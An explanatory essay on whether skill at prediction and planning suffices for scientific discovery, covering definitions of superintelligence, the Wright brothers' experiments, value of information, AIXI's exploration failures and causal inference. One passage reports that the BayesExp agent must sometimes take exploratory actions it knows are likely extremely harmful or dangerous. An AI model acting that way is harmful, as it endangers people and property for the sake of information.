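# What superintelligence needs beyond prediction and planning: experiment, engineering and empirical feedback

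## How superintelligence has been defined, and what scientific discovery involves

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that far outperforms the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Many of the hopes and fears about it depend on science and engineering, since a machine that made discoveries faster than people do could cure diseases, build weapons or design better machines. Several influential authors describe its intelligence as very great skill at prediction, which means assigning probabilities to what someone will observe, and planning, which means choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal. The sufficiency claim is the view that these two skills, if developed far enough, include every mental capacity that discovery needs. Scientists and engineers also build apparatus, ruin samples, investigate odd readings and repair what broke, and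 it is not obvious that prediction and planning cover all of this.

### The definitions

Superintelligence has no single accepted definition. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that many people want a crisp definition but that he knows of no standard one. He defines superintelligence as a system that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined.

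One of the oldest definitions of superintelligence still in use comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But he thought that getting the first such machine right would take "speculation, theory, and experiment", and that the machine itself would need good enough inputs and outputs to learn from experience. If its successors also need experiments, the speed of those experiments will limit the speed of the explosion.

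Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted something a mathematician could write down. They examined more than 70 other definitions, by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then proposed that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in observations and sends out actions; the environment is whatever it acts on. Along with each observation comes a reward, a number for how well things are going. Their measure is

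Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is one environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight and simple worlds count for more.

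That weighting is an example of a prior, the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Legg and Hutter use a puzzle from intelligence tests to show why a reasoner needs one. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule for the kth term is 2k, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Since both rules fit the data, a reasoner needs a prior to choose between them, and one that favours simple rules would favour 2k.

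Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a prior. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results so that they total 1. In a game from Legg and Hutter's paper, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose the player starts out 90% sure that the coins are fair and gives 10% to both being weighted to land heads nine times in ten. Fair coins produce two heads a quarter of the time and the weighted ones 81% of the time, so if two heads come up, the probability of weighted coins rises from 10% to about 26%. After a second pair of heads it is about 54%. The best guess for the next toss is "one head" at the start and, narrowly, after the first pair, but "two" after the second, so updating has changed the player's prediction and therefore the plan. A prior of zero stays at zero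 whatever happens. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability for that reason.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent can also earn credit by finding things out. They compare an agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 a round with one that spends 80 rounds trying different actions, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. The explorer's total reward is lower after 100 rounds, 36 to 90, but higher after 1,000, 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter complain that rival tests only pose problems to a passive solver, when success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

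The terms "prediction" and "planning" come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He was writing about goals rather than science. He wanted to argue that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so he needed a sense of "intelligence" with no goals built into it. He also allowed that an agent might be superintelligent without being fully skilled at means-ends reasoning in every domain.

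*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans do, a single quantity of general mental effectiveness, and the 2012 formula. The difference is important for scientific discovery because a machine that can do every cognitive task humans do can, by definition, do the mental part of science, while a machine with enormous skill at prediction and planning can do it only if the sufficiency claim is true.

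### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Bourgon's colleagues, brought a similar two-part definition to a wide readership in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, where steering includes planning, decision-making, design and getting around obstacles. They give their formal reasons in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement.

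If a forecaster thinks the sky is blue with probability 0.8, and the score is the probability they gave to the true answer, an honest report scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, having dropped the second term). Claiming certainty that the sky is blue would score 0.8 on average, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, reporting q gives an expected score of 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.8, so an honest report scores best. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule also gives the same total whether the forecaster treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. Prediction therefore has an objective score, and good predictors with the same information should converge on the same forecasts.

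Steering does not converge in this way, because two equally able generals may want opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), it acts as though it assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest average utility. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any mind doing a hard task very effectively is doing belief-like work and preference-satisfying work, whatever its internal structure. But the theorem takes probabilities as given, so Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives beliefs and utilities together, better supports the division into these two kinds of work.

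Both results concern how to grade or describe what a mind does, not where good forecasts come from. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They say that predicting the physical world may mean designing an experiment, starting to build it and realising halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and they count that work as steering in the service of prediction. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, they add that they use the word "intelligence" for capabilities, not for any particular inner process. This makes the sufficiency claim easy to accept but hard to apply to a particular machine. If every useful mental act is prediction or steering by definition, we can know that a machine is good at some kinds of each without knowing whether it can do the kinds that a laboratory needs.

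*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the book merges understanding with acting. It points out that steering also needs "feedback, memory, actuators, and persistent goals". Memory is part of the mind, but that list also includes things outside it, since an actuator is a device such as a motor or a robot arm.

The review also describes large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as prediction without steering. Developers first train these neural networks to assign probabilities to the next word or word-fragment in a vast body of text, using the logarithmic score. The review's description fits that stage, but developers now also train the models with rewards for completing tasks and connect them to tools so that they work as agents. An agent that plans also needs a world model, the part that forecasts what its actions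 would lead to. People disagree about how good a world model can be if it is learned from text alone.

### Learning and competence

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the standard definitions failed to separate the ability to learn from the ability to perform tasks. People call a child intelligent for how well the child learns, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines a brilliant scientist who can't form long-term memories because of a drug, but whose colleagues would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. Software companies routinely separate the two abilities by training a system and then releasing a fixed copy that performs tasks without learning anything more.

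The objection applies to Good, who measured only performance, and less to Legg and Hutter. They say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long each gets to learn, and their measure favours agents that learn fast. Drexler's distinction matters in practice for discovery. His scientist could solve a hard problem in an afternoon but could not run a two-year research programme, because each experiment would have to start from what the scientist knew before taking the drug. Notes would help up to a point. A released language model is in a similar position. Its internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it finds out lasts only as long as the text it is processing or the files it keeps.

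### Discovery as a loop

Most research repeats the same steps, though rarely in a strict order. Someone picks a problem, invents hypotheses, chooses a test, carries it out, interprets the result and, in engineering at least, builds something that works. When what they built later goes wrong, they have a new problem to work on.

Wilbur and Orville Wright went through this loop several times. Wilbur had chosen to work on controlling an aircraft in the air, a problem he thought others had neglected. In the summer of 1901 the brothers ran into a different problem when their new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They mainly suspected an error in either Otto Lilienthal's published table of lift for curved wings or the Smeaton coefficient, a much older number for the pressure of moving air that engineers put at about 0.005.

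A full-size glider could not separate the two numbers, since both went into the same calculation. The Wrights first mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a bicycle and pedalled it, which gave a crude answer. They then built a wind tunnel from a wooden box about six feet long and put a balance made of hacksaw blades and spoke wire inside it. The balance compared the lift of a model wing with the push of the same airflow on flat plates, so the result did not depend on the Smeaton coefficient. They tested as many as 200 wing shapes over a few weeks that autumn.

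Lilienthal's table turned out to be roughly right for the wing he had used. The Smeaton coefficient was too high, and the true value was nearer 0.0033. Tunnel tests also showed that long, narrow wings did better than the stubby ones the brothers had been flying. Their 1902 glider had the lift they predicted, but in some turns it slid sideways into the sand. They solved this by making the fixed tail movable. In 1903 they added an engine and propellers. A propeller shaft cracked during tests on the coast of North Carolina, and Orville went home to Ohio to make stronger ones. On 17 December the machine flew, and its longest flight lasted 59 seconds.

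### Three possible answers

At each step of the loop, the Wrights' advantage over a less successful inventor can be explained in three ways. It may already be part of prediction and planning. It may be a further mental capacity, one that a mind could lack while being superb at the other two. Or it may be access to the world, meaning instruments, materials, time and the chance to look, rather than anything mental. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the habit of forgetting this last possibility "thinkism".

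| Step | Prediction and planning include it if… | It is a further capacity if… | What is missing is access if… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a problem | a planner can estimate what each solution would be worth and cost | judging that a problem is ripe takes a research taste that no forecast supplies | nobody has yet seen the odd result that poses the problem |
| Invent hypotheses | a search through possible explanations reaches the right one | forming a new idea differs from weighing ideas already on a list | the clue that would suggest the idea is not in any record |
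| Choose a test | a test is one more action, which a planner can rank by what it should reveal | good choices rest on a sense that researchers cannot spell out | no available instrument can make the telling measurement |
| Carry it out | each movement is a planned act with a predicted effect | the work needs know-how that comes only with practice | there is no laboratory, no sample or no time |
| Interpret the result | it is enough to update on how well each hypothesis forecast the result | someone must notice that every hypothesis is wrong, or that the instrument is | the data are too few or too noisy for any mind |
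| Build something that works | design is planning with a good model of the device | engineering judgement is a skill of its own | only the finished device shows its faults |

More than one answer can hold at the same step, and the answers can differ between steps. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking AI on a single scale of intelligence, because they expect it to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Such a system could be far better than the Wrights at interpreting wind tunnel data and much worse at building the balance.

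The answer also depends on how much computation the machine has. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, defines superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, within the laws of physics. At that extreme, some steps become unnecessary. Legg and Hutter's theoretical best agent, AIXI, never has to invent a hypothesis, because it starts with every computable one. No computer can run AIXI. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is reasonable in a definition but can mislead in a forecast, because a step that an unlimited machine can do by search alone may require a separate ability in a machine that can examine only a thousand possibilities.

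More computation cannot always replace access to the world. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, claims only that a superintelligence would equal or beat humans in every cognitive domain. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no human could point to a predictable error in its estimate. The equations of air flow had been in print since the 1840s, and with unlimited computation the Wright brothers could have calculated the lift of all their wings without a wind tunnel. Nobody in 1901 could solve those equations for a real wing, but a tunnel built from a wooden box gave the answer in weeks. No amount of computation, however, would have found the weak spot in a particular steel shaft before somebody inspected it or ran the engine.

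## Experiment as planning to gain information

The Wright brothers built their wind tunnel because they wanted to fly and did not know which of two numbers was wrong. A supporter of the sufficiency claim can say that this goal and this uncertainty fully explain the tunnel. A planner who is unsure how the world works, and who would act differently depending on the answer, will often do better by finding out first. Finding out takes time and resources, so a good planner does it whenever the expected benefit outweighs them, without needing curiosity as a separate drive.

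Yudkowsky and Soares, who count designing and building an experiment as steering, reach the same conclusion starting from prediction. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that good predictions "don't come free", and they add that choosing what to think about next also takes strategy. They are warning that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. But if they are right, their definition of intelligence already includes choosing a test.

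### What a test is worth

In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that it will bring. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the competing hypotheses and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 bits when one hypothesis is certain and 2 bits when four are equally likely. The formula is

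EIG = H(now) − Σ p(y) · H(after y)

where y runs over the possible results of the test and p(y) is the probability the planner gives to each.

Ronald Howard, an American engineer, asked in 1966 what a test is worth to someone who has a decision to make. His value of information is

VOI = Σ p(y) · max E[U | a, y] − max E[U | a]

where U is the payoff, E[U] is its expected value, a is an action, and each "max" picks the action with the highest expected payoff. In the first term the planner chooses after seeing the result, and in the second without it. A planner can always ignore a result, so a free test never has a negative value, and it has a positive one if some possible result would change the choice. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. It is the mathematical core of the argument that planners will experiment. Real tests cost time and money, which the planner subtracts.

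Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, calls expected information gain a special case of value of information. The two are equal when the payoff is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true hypothesis. They can differ with other payoffs.

Suppose a patient's illness has four equally likely causes, each with its own treatment. The doctor can give only one treatment, which has a value of 100 if it fits the cause and 0 if it does not. Without a test, the expected value is 25. Test A splits the causes into two pairs, which gives 1 bit of information. Test B separates one cause from the other three. It identifies the cause a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three possibilities, so it gives 0.81 bits on average. Both tests raise the expected value to 50, because each has two possible results and the doctor can choose a different treatment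 for each result, covering two of the four causes. If test A gives the wrong result 10% of the time, its information drops to 0.53 bits, but the expected value drops only to 45.

The table adds what happens if the doctor can follow up with perfect yes/no tests that split the causes in any way.

| First test | Information gain | Expected payoff if the doctor treats at once | Expected payoff after one more perfect test | Average number of further perfect tests needed for certainty |
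|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| A | 1 bit | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 0.81 bits | 50 | 75 | 1.25 |
| A with 10% errors | 0.53 bits | 45 | 90 | 1.65 |

In this example, tests that provide more bits of information bring the doctor closer to complete knowledge, as the last column shows. Ranking the tests by payoff gives a different order. Test B provides more information than the unreliable version of test A, and it is the better choice if treatment has to start at once. If there is time for one more test, B is the worse choice, because it usually leaves three possible causes, which a single yes/no test cannot tell apart. If all four causes responded to the same drug, every test would provide as many bits as before, but none would help the doctor choose a treatment.

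Information gain therefore suits a scientist whose only aim is to know. A planner with another aim has to predict how the result will affect later decisions and tests, which is harder to calculate.

### How AIXI explores

AIXI, the theoretical best agent under Legg and Hutter's measure, looks ahead in this way with no limit on computation. Hutter described it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

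AIXI starts with a list of every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It gives shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter's measure does with environments, so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program at about a millionth. This is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. It forecasts what would follow any action by taking the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts, written ξ.

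It then plans by a method called expectimax:

V(h) = max Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(h, a, e)]

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is the next action, e is the observation that follows and r is the reward that comes with it. The sum is over possible observations and the max is over actions. The V on the right is the same calculation one step later. This recursion stops at the horizon, the point after which AIXI no longer counts rewards.

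AIXI explores, though its formula has no term for curiosity, because it makes each later choice after seeing the earlier observations, just as Howard's planner does. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever either always gives 1, with probability 30%, or always gives nothing. With one pull left, the second lever has an expected reward of 0.3, so AIXI chooses the first. With two pulls left, trying the second lever first has an expected total of 0.95, less than the 1.0 from the safe lever. With three pulls left, the expected total is 1.6 against 1.5, so AIXI tries the second lever and switches to the first if it gets nothing. AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough about its world. Some engineers give their agents a bonus for anything new, but AIXI doesn't need one, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, because useful exploration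 already earns more reward in the long run.

### Where AIXI stops too soon

Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI would eventually do as well, on average over time, as an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a short version of the proof.

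In one example world, an agent can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 a round. Leaving leads into a corridor that gives no reward and takes up almost all of the time before the horizon, and the corridor is longer the later the agent leaves. If AIXI kept leaving now and then forever, it would come to expect almost no reward when it left, because an agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate along the path it actually takes. But the true program is among those AIXI considers, and its weight never falls because its forecasts are never wrong. If that weight is 1%, AIXI must value staying at at least 1% of 0.5, or 0.005. Once the corridors are so long that AIXI values leaving at less than that, it stays for good.

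A second world is identical up to that moment, but from then on leaving gives a reward of 1 per round. AIXI has had the same experiences in both worlds, so it never leaves in the second one either and forever misses half the available reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports a similar result from running a rough approximation of AIXI in small mazes. Each maze had at least one tile that gave a reward with a fixed probability. In a 10-by-10 maze, the agent nearly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a 20-by-20 maze, it settled at a poor reward tile and never found a better one. How much it explored depended on its initial beliefs. It explored more, and collected more reward, when it started out uncertain about the walls as well as the location of the reward.

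A bad enough prior can prevent exploration almost entirely. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "always pull the left lever". It adds a hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again after the first disobedience. A prior that gives this hypothesis most of the weight is called dogmatic. While the agent obeys, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the agent's ordinary beliefs, so no observation can count against it. If the hypothesis has 99% of the weight, the agent expects disobedience to earn at most about 1% of the maximum reward. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects more reward than that from obeying.

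The rule can be very poor. If the task is to guess a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the rule gets every third guess right, AIXI will also get a third right, which is worse than tossing a coin. On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the lowest possible value.

This is a serious problem for the sufficiency claim, because the dogmatic agent is good at both prediction and planning. It plans perfectly, given its beliefs. It also learns to forecast what it will observe, since its only false belief is about an action it never takes. A proper scoring rule compares forecasts with what the forecaster then sees, so it would never penalise that belief.

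Leike and Hutter regard such a prior as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to define a natural one. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and some languages make the punishing worlds short to describe. The choice of language hardly matters for a system that only observes, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of errors. But an agent chooses its own evidence, so it may never correct a mistaken prior. People and AI systems that learn from human records are unlikely to be this dogmatic, because they start with many examples of new things turning out well. More plausibly, a machine might be slightly too sure that an untried method is bad and so never collect the evidence that would change its forecast.

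Orseau writes in the abstract of his follow-up paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), that AIXI's behaviour is sometimes suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one". Given its beliefs, more exploration would have been a waste. His theorem is compatible with the view that experiment is a kind of planning, but it refutes the stronger idea that perfect planning, from any starting beliefs, will eventually uncover everything worth knowing.

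### Repairs

One repair is to reward the agent for learning. Orseau and others designed knowledge-seeking agents, which plan as AIXI does but try to collect information instead of reward. An early version sought out surprising observations, so it could get stuck watching noise. A screen that shows one of 1,024 symbols at random provides 10 bits of surprise each time the agent looks, even after there is nothing left to learn from it. A later version seeks information gain in Lindley's sense, so it has no reason to keep watching once it is sure that the screen is random. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), such agents learn their environment perfectly in the limit.

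Information-seeking agents aim only to gain information. When Aslanides and colleagues put one in a maze, it found the reward tile early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. An engineer would want it to stop at some point and use what it had learned. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does this. It follows AIXI's plan until the expected information gain rises above a threshold, then explores for a full horizon before returning to the plan. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring.

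Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, is simpler. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. Then it updates on what happened and picks again. If the hypothesis was too optimistic, the agent finds that the rewards are lower than predicted. It may learn nothing from acting on a hypothesis that was too pessimistic, but sooner or later it will pick a better one and find that higher rewards are available. Leike and three colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero in the long run. Even an agent with a dogmatic prior would occasionally act on a hypothesis it thought unlikely, and could discover that it isn't punished for disobeying.

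*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that an agent can, without planning ahead, come as close as its designers like to the best possible performance in the limit. The agent forecasts its future reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest forecast, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Blind trial and error can therefore replace well-chosen experiments if time is unlimited, but the theorem does not establish how long it would take.

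In the mazes, Thompson sampling usually did worse than the approximation of AIXI. The Thompson sampling agent would pick a tile, walk there and wait, but it could plan only six steps ahead, so it could not usefully target tiles further away. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per move, because Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis at a time and needs less computation.

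Leike and Hutter point out that, to meet its guarantee, BayesExp must sometimes take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Similarly, a chemist determined never to miss a useful reaction would have to mix every chemical in the store with every other, including combinations expected to explode. A guarantee about the limit also does not ensure that the agent does well. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that kills itself on the first step and counts as optimal from then on, because no later action could earn it any reward.

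These repairs weaken the claim that experiment needs nothing beyond prediction and planning. An agent using BayesExp or Thompson sampling explores even when it calculates that exploring will not increase its expected reward. One could call this willingness to explore a further capacity, or a precaution that a wise planner would take against errors in its prior. Either way, Bostrom's "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning" does not guarantee it.

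### The cost of planning, and missing hypotheses

No machine can carry out AIXI's calculation. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even a program allowed to revise its answer forever is not guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choice, although such a program can settle on a choice whose expected reward is within any given margin of the best. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic program can match the best possible performance in every computable world, even on average over time. The proof uses a world that runs a copy of the agent's program to compute its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

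Such a world is unlikely to matter in practice, but the computation needed to look ahead is a problem in any world. The maze agent had five possible actions at each step and could see up to 16 patterns of walls around it. That allows up to 262 billion sequences of actions and observations over six steps, of which the agent sampled 600. The number of hypotheses grows just as fast, and there are about 70 billion ways to fill a 6-by-6 maze with two kinds of tile. An agent in a chemistry laboratory would have far more than five possible actions at each step, and so many more sequences to consider.

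Genewein and colleagues note that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Progress comes from better priors and from shortcuts that direct the search to promising options. The most common shortcut for choosing experiments is to pick the next test by its expected information gain and ignore what comes after. In the doctor's case, this would favour test B over the unreliable test A even with time for another test. Good scientists presumably have better shortcuts, which may be what people mean by research taste. Only a planner with unlimited computing power could do without shortcuts. A real machine could have excellent ones for chess or software and poor ones for biology, so how well current AI systems choose tests has to be measured.

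All these calculations also assume that the hypotheses include the truth, or something close enough to it. Theorists call this the grain of truth condition, and Kim and Lee assume a version of it in their proof. AIXI meets the condition in any computable world, but AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to address this by letting universal agents reason about one another.

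An ordinary planner has a much shorter list of hypotheses. Information gain can rank tests between the hypotheses on that list, but it can't add new ones. If the patient has a fifth disease that the doctor never considered, two perfect tests will still eliminate three of the four causes on the list. The calculated gain will be 2 bits, and the doctor will be certain of the wrong diagnosis. Murphy's program guards against this by checking how well its best model fits the data, especially new results. If the errors are too large, it prompts a language model for new models.

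### Why a pure predictor does not experiment

AIXI experiments because it chooses actions and collects rewards, whereas a language model does neither during pretraining. Its predictions of the next word don't affect which passage it receives next, so pretraining cannot favour models that would take measurements.

Letting the system choose what it observes would not be enough, because if its only aim were still a good prediction score, it would do best to observe something easy to predict. Its prediction loss would be zero for a blank wall and 1 bit per toss for a fair coin, but may be several bits for a new experiment. A theory in neuroscience, the free energy principle, holds that brains act to keep surprise low. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that agents that minimize surprise prefer highly predictable states, whereas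 a reward for information gain produces curiosity. Defenders of the theory reply that an animal expects to eat and move about, so an empty dark room would surprise it, but such expectations function as goals.

The system would have a reason to experiment if somebody fixed the questions in advance. A forecaster who will have to state the lift of 200 wing shapes next month, and who cares about the score, should build a wind tunnel now. This forecaster is planning, because they are choosing actions today for their effect on a later score. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that excellent prediction of the physical world takes steering, but training a system to predict does not necessarily give it any tendency to steer towards experiments.

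A text predictor can still describe a good experiment. Its training text contains many of them, and predicting the next line of a scientist's notes may require working out what the scientist ought to try. Genewein and colleagues think large predictors may approximate the predictive half of AIXI, and that developers would have to add planning through search or training with rewards. They consider it an open question how closely today's additions match AIXI's planning. Without such additions, a predictor has only the observations that other people chose to record, and some questions about cause and effect can't be answered from any number of those observations.

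## Why observation alone cannot settle some causal questions

Suppose a system can watch two quantities, X and Y, for as long as it likes but can't change either of them. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and follows the bell curve that statisticians call Gaussian, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Two causal models fit this pattern:

Model A: Y = 0.8X + noise (X causes Y)

Model B: X = 0.8Y + noise (Y causes X)

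In both models the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 0.36, which brings the variance of the effect to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The two models give every possible set of observations the same probability. For example, if X happens to be 2, Y will average 1.6 under either model. Bayesian updating therefore can't favour either, so a system that starts at 50:50 between them will still be at 50:50 after a billion observations, even if its predictions are as good as they can be.

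The models predict different results if someone sets X to 2. Under model A, Y will average 1.6. Under model B, Y will average 0, because X has no influence on Y and setting X only breaks its dependence on Y. Setting a variable from outside is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this one as do(X = 2) to distinguish it from observing that X is 2.

Further observation has an expected information gain of 0 bits about which model is correct, while a single large intervention on X has one of nearly 1 bit. If someone sets X to 10, Y will be close to 8 under model A and close to 0 under model B, and the noise will almost never be large enough to hide the difference. This test is valuable to an engineer who wants to raise Y, because it shows whether raising X would work, but the engineer needs some way to set X.

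### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

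| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What share of patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention (doing) | What share would survive if everyone took the drug, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would have lived if they had taken the drug? | about 2% |

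In the hospital records, treated patients survive more often because doctors give the drug to the people it helps. A forecaster can correctly use this pattern to predict who will survive. But an official who took it as a reason to give everyone the drug would cut overall survival from 44%, under the doctors' own practice, to 25%.

Even experiments can leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The second case matches an example in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), if we read its two variables as treatment and survival. No trial of this kind can distinguish the two cases, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated.

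### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a causal hierarchy theorem, which states that in almost every causal system, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. Here "almost every" means that a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem allows hidden causes, but it assumes a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values, and no loops in which a variable affects itself through others. Ibeling and Icard extend a version of it to infinitely many variables.

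For every causal model, there is another that gives the same probabilities to everything a passive observer could see but a different result for some intervention. If the variables are related, the second model can have a single hidden variable that drives all of them, while none of them influences another. If they are unrelated, the second model can add an influence that cancels out in the observed data.

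Bareinboim and colleagues point out that neither more data nor more computing time closes the gap. Thinking harder might get a superintelligence past most obstacles, but it would not close this gap. Even with the Solomonoff prior and unlimited computation, a predictor that could only watch would keep models A and B at their initial weights.

The gap between what observation and intervention reveal can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description covers every observational answer, but the length of a description covering the answers about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. Doubling the number of variables therefore roughly quadruples the information an observer lacks. These are worst cases, and the gap will be smaller in many real systems.

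### How many experiments it takes

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. There are 25 possible graphs without loops for three variables, and more than 10⁴⁶ for 16 variables. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many experiments are needed to find the correct graph.

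In a randomised experiment, the experimenter sets the values of one or more variables by chance. This cuts each randomised variable off from its usual causes, so the experiment shows what the variable affects but not what normally affects it. If each experiment can randomise only one of N variables, N − 1 experiments are always enough to work out the causal relations among them, and in the worst case all N − 1 are necessary (15 experiments for 16 variables). The last variable needs no experiment of its own, because the other experiments already show which variables are linked to it and which of those links run towards it. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the number needed in the worst case.

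Randomising many variables at once, each independently of the others, reduces the number of experiments needed for N variables to log₂(N) + 1 when N is a power of two, so 16 variables need only 5. If the 16 variables are numbered from 0000 to 1111 in binary, the first experiment randomises the eight whose first digit is 1, the second randomises the eight whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one of these four experiments randomises one of them and leaves the other alone, which reveals any arrow from the randomised variable to the other. All four experiments randomise variable 1111, which hides its causes, so the fifth "experiment" is observation with no intervention.

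If each experiment can randomise at most k of the N variables, and k is less than N/2, the worst case requires (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k experiments.

| Variables randomised at once | Experiments needed for N = 16 in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| up to 2 | 11 |
| up to 4 | 7 |
| any number | 5 |

Clever design therefore cuts the number of experiments by two-thirds, but only if the experimenter has equipment that can control eight variables at a time.

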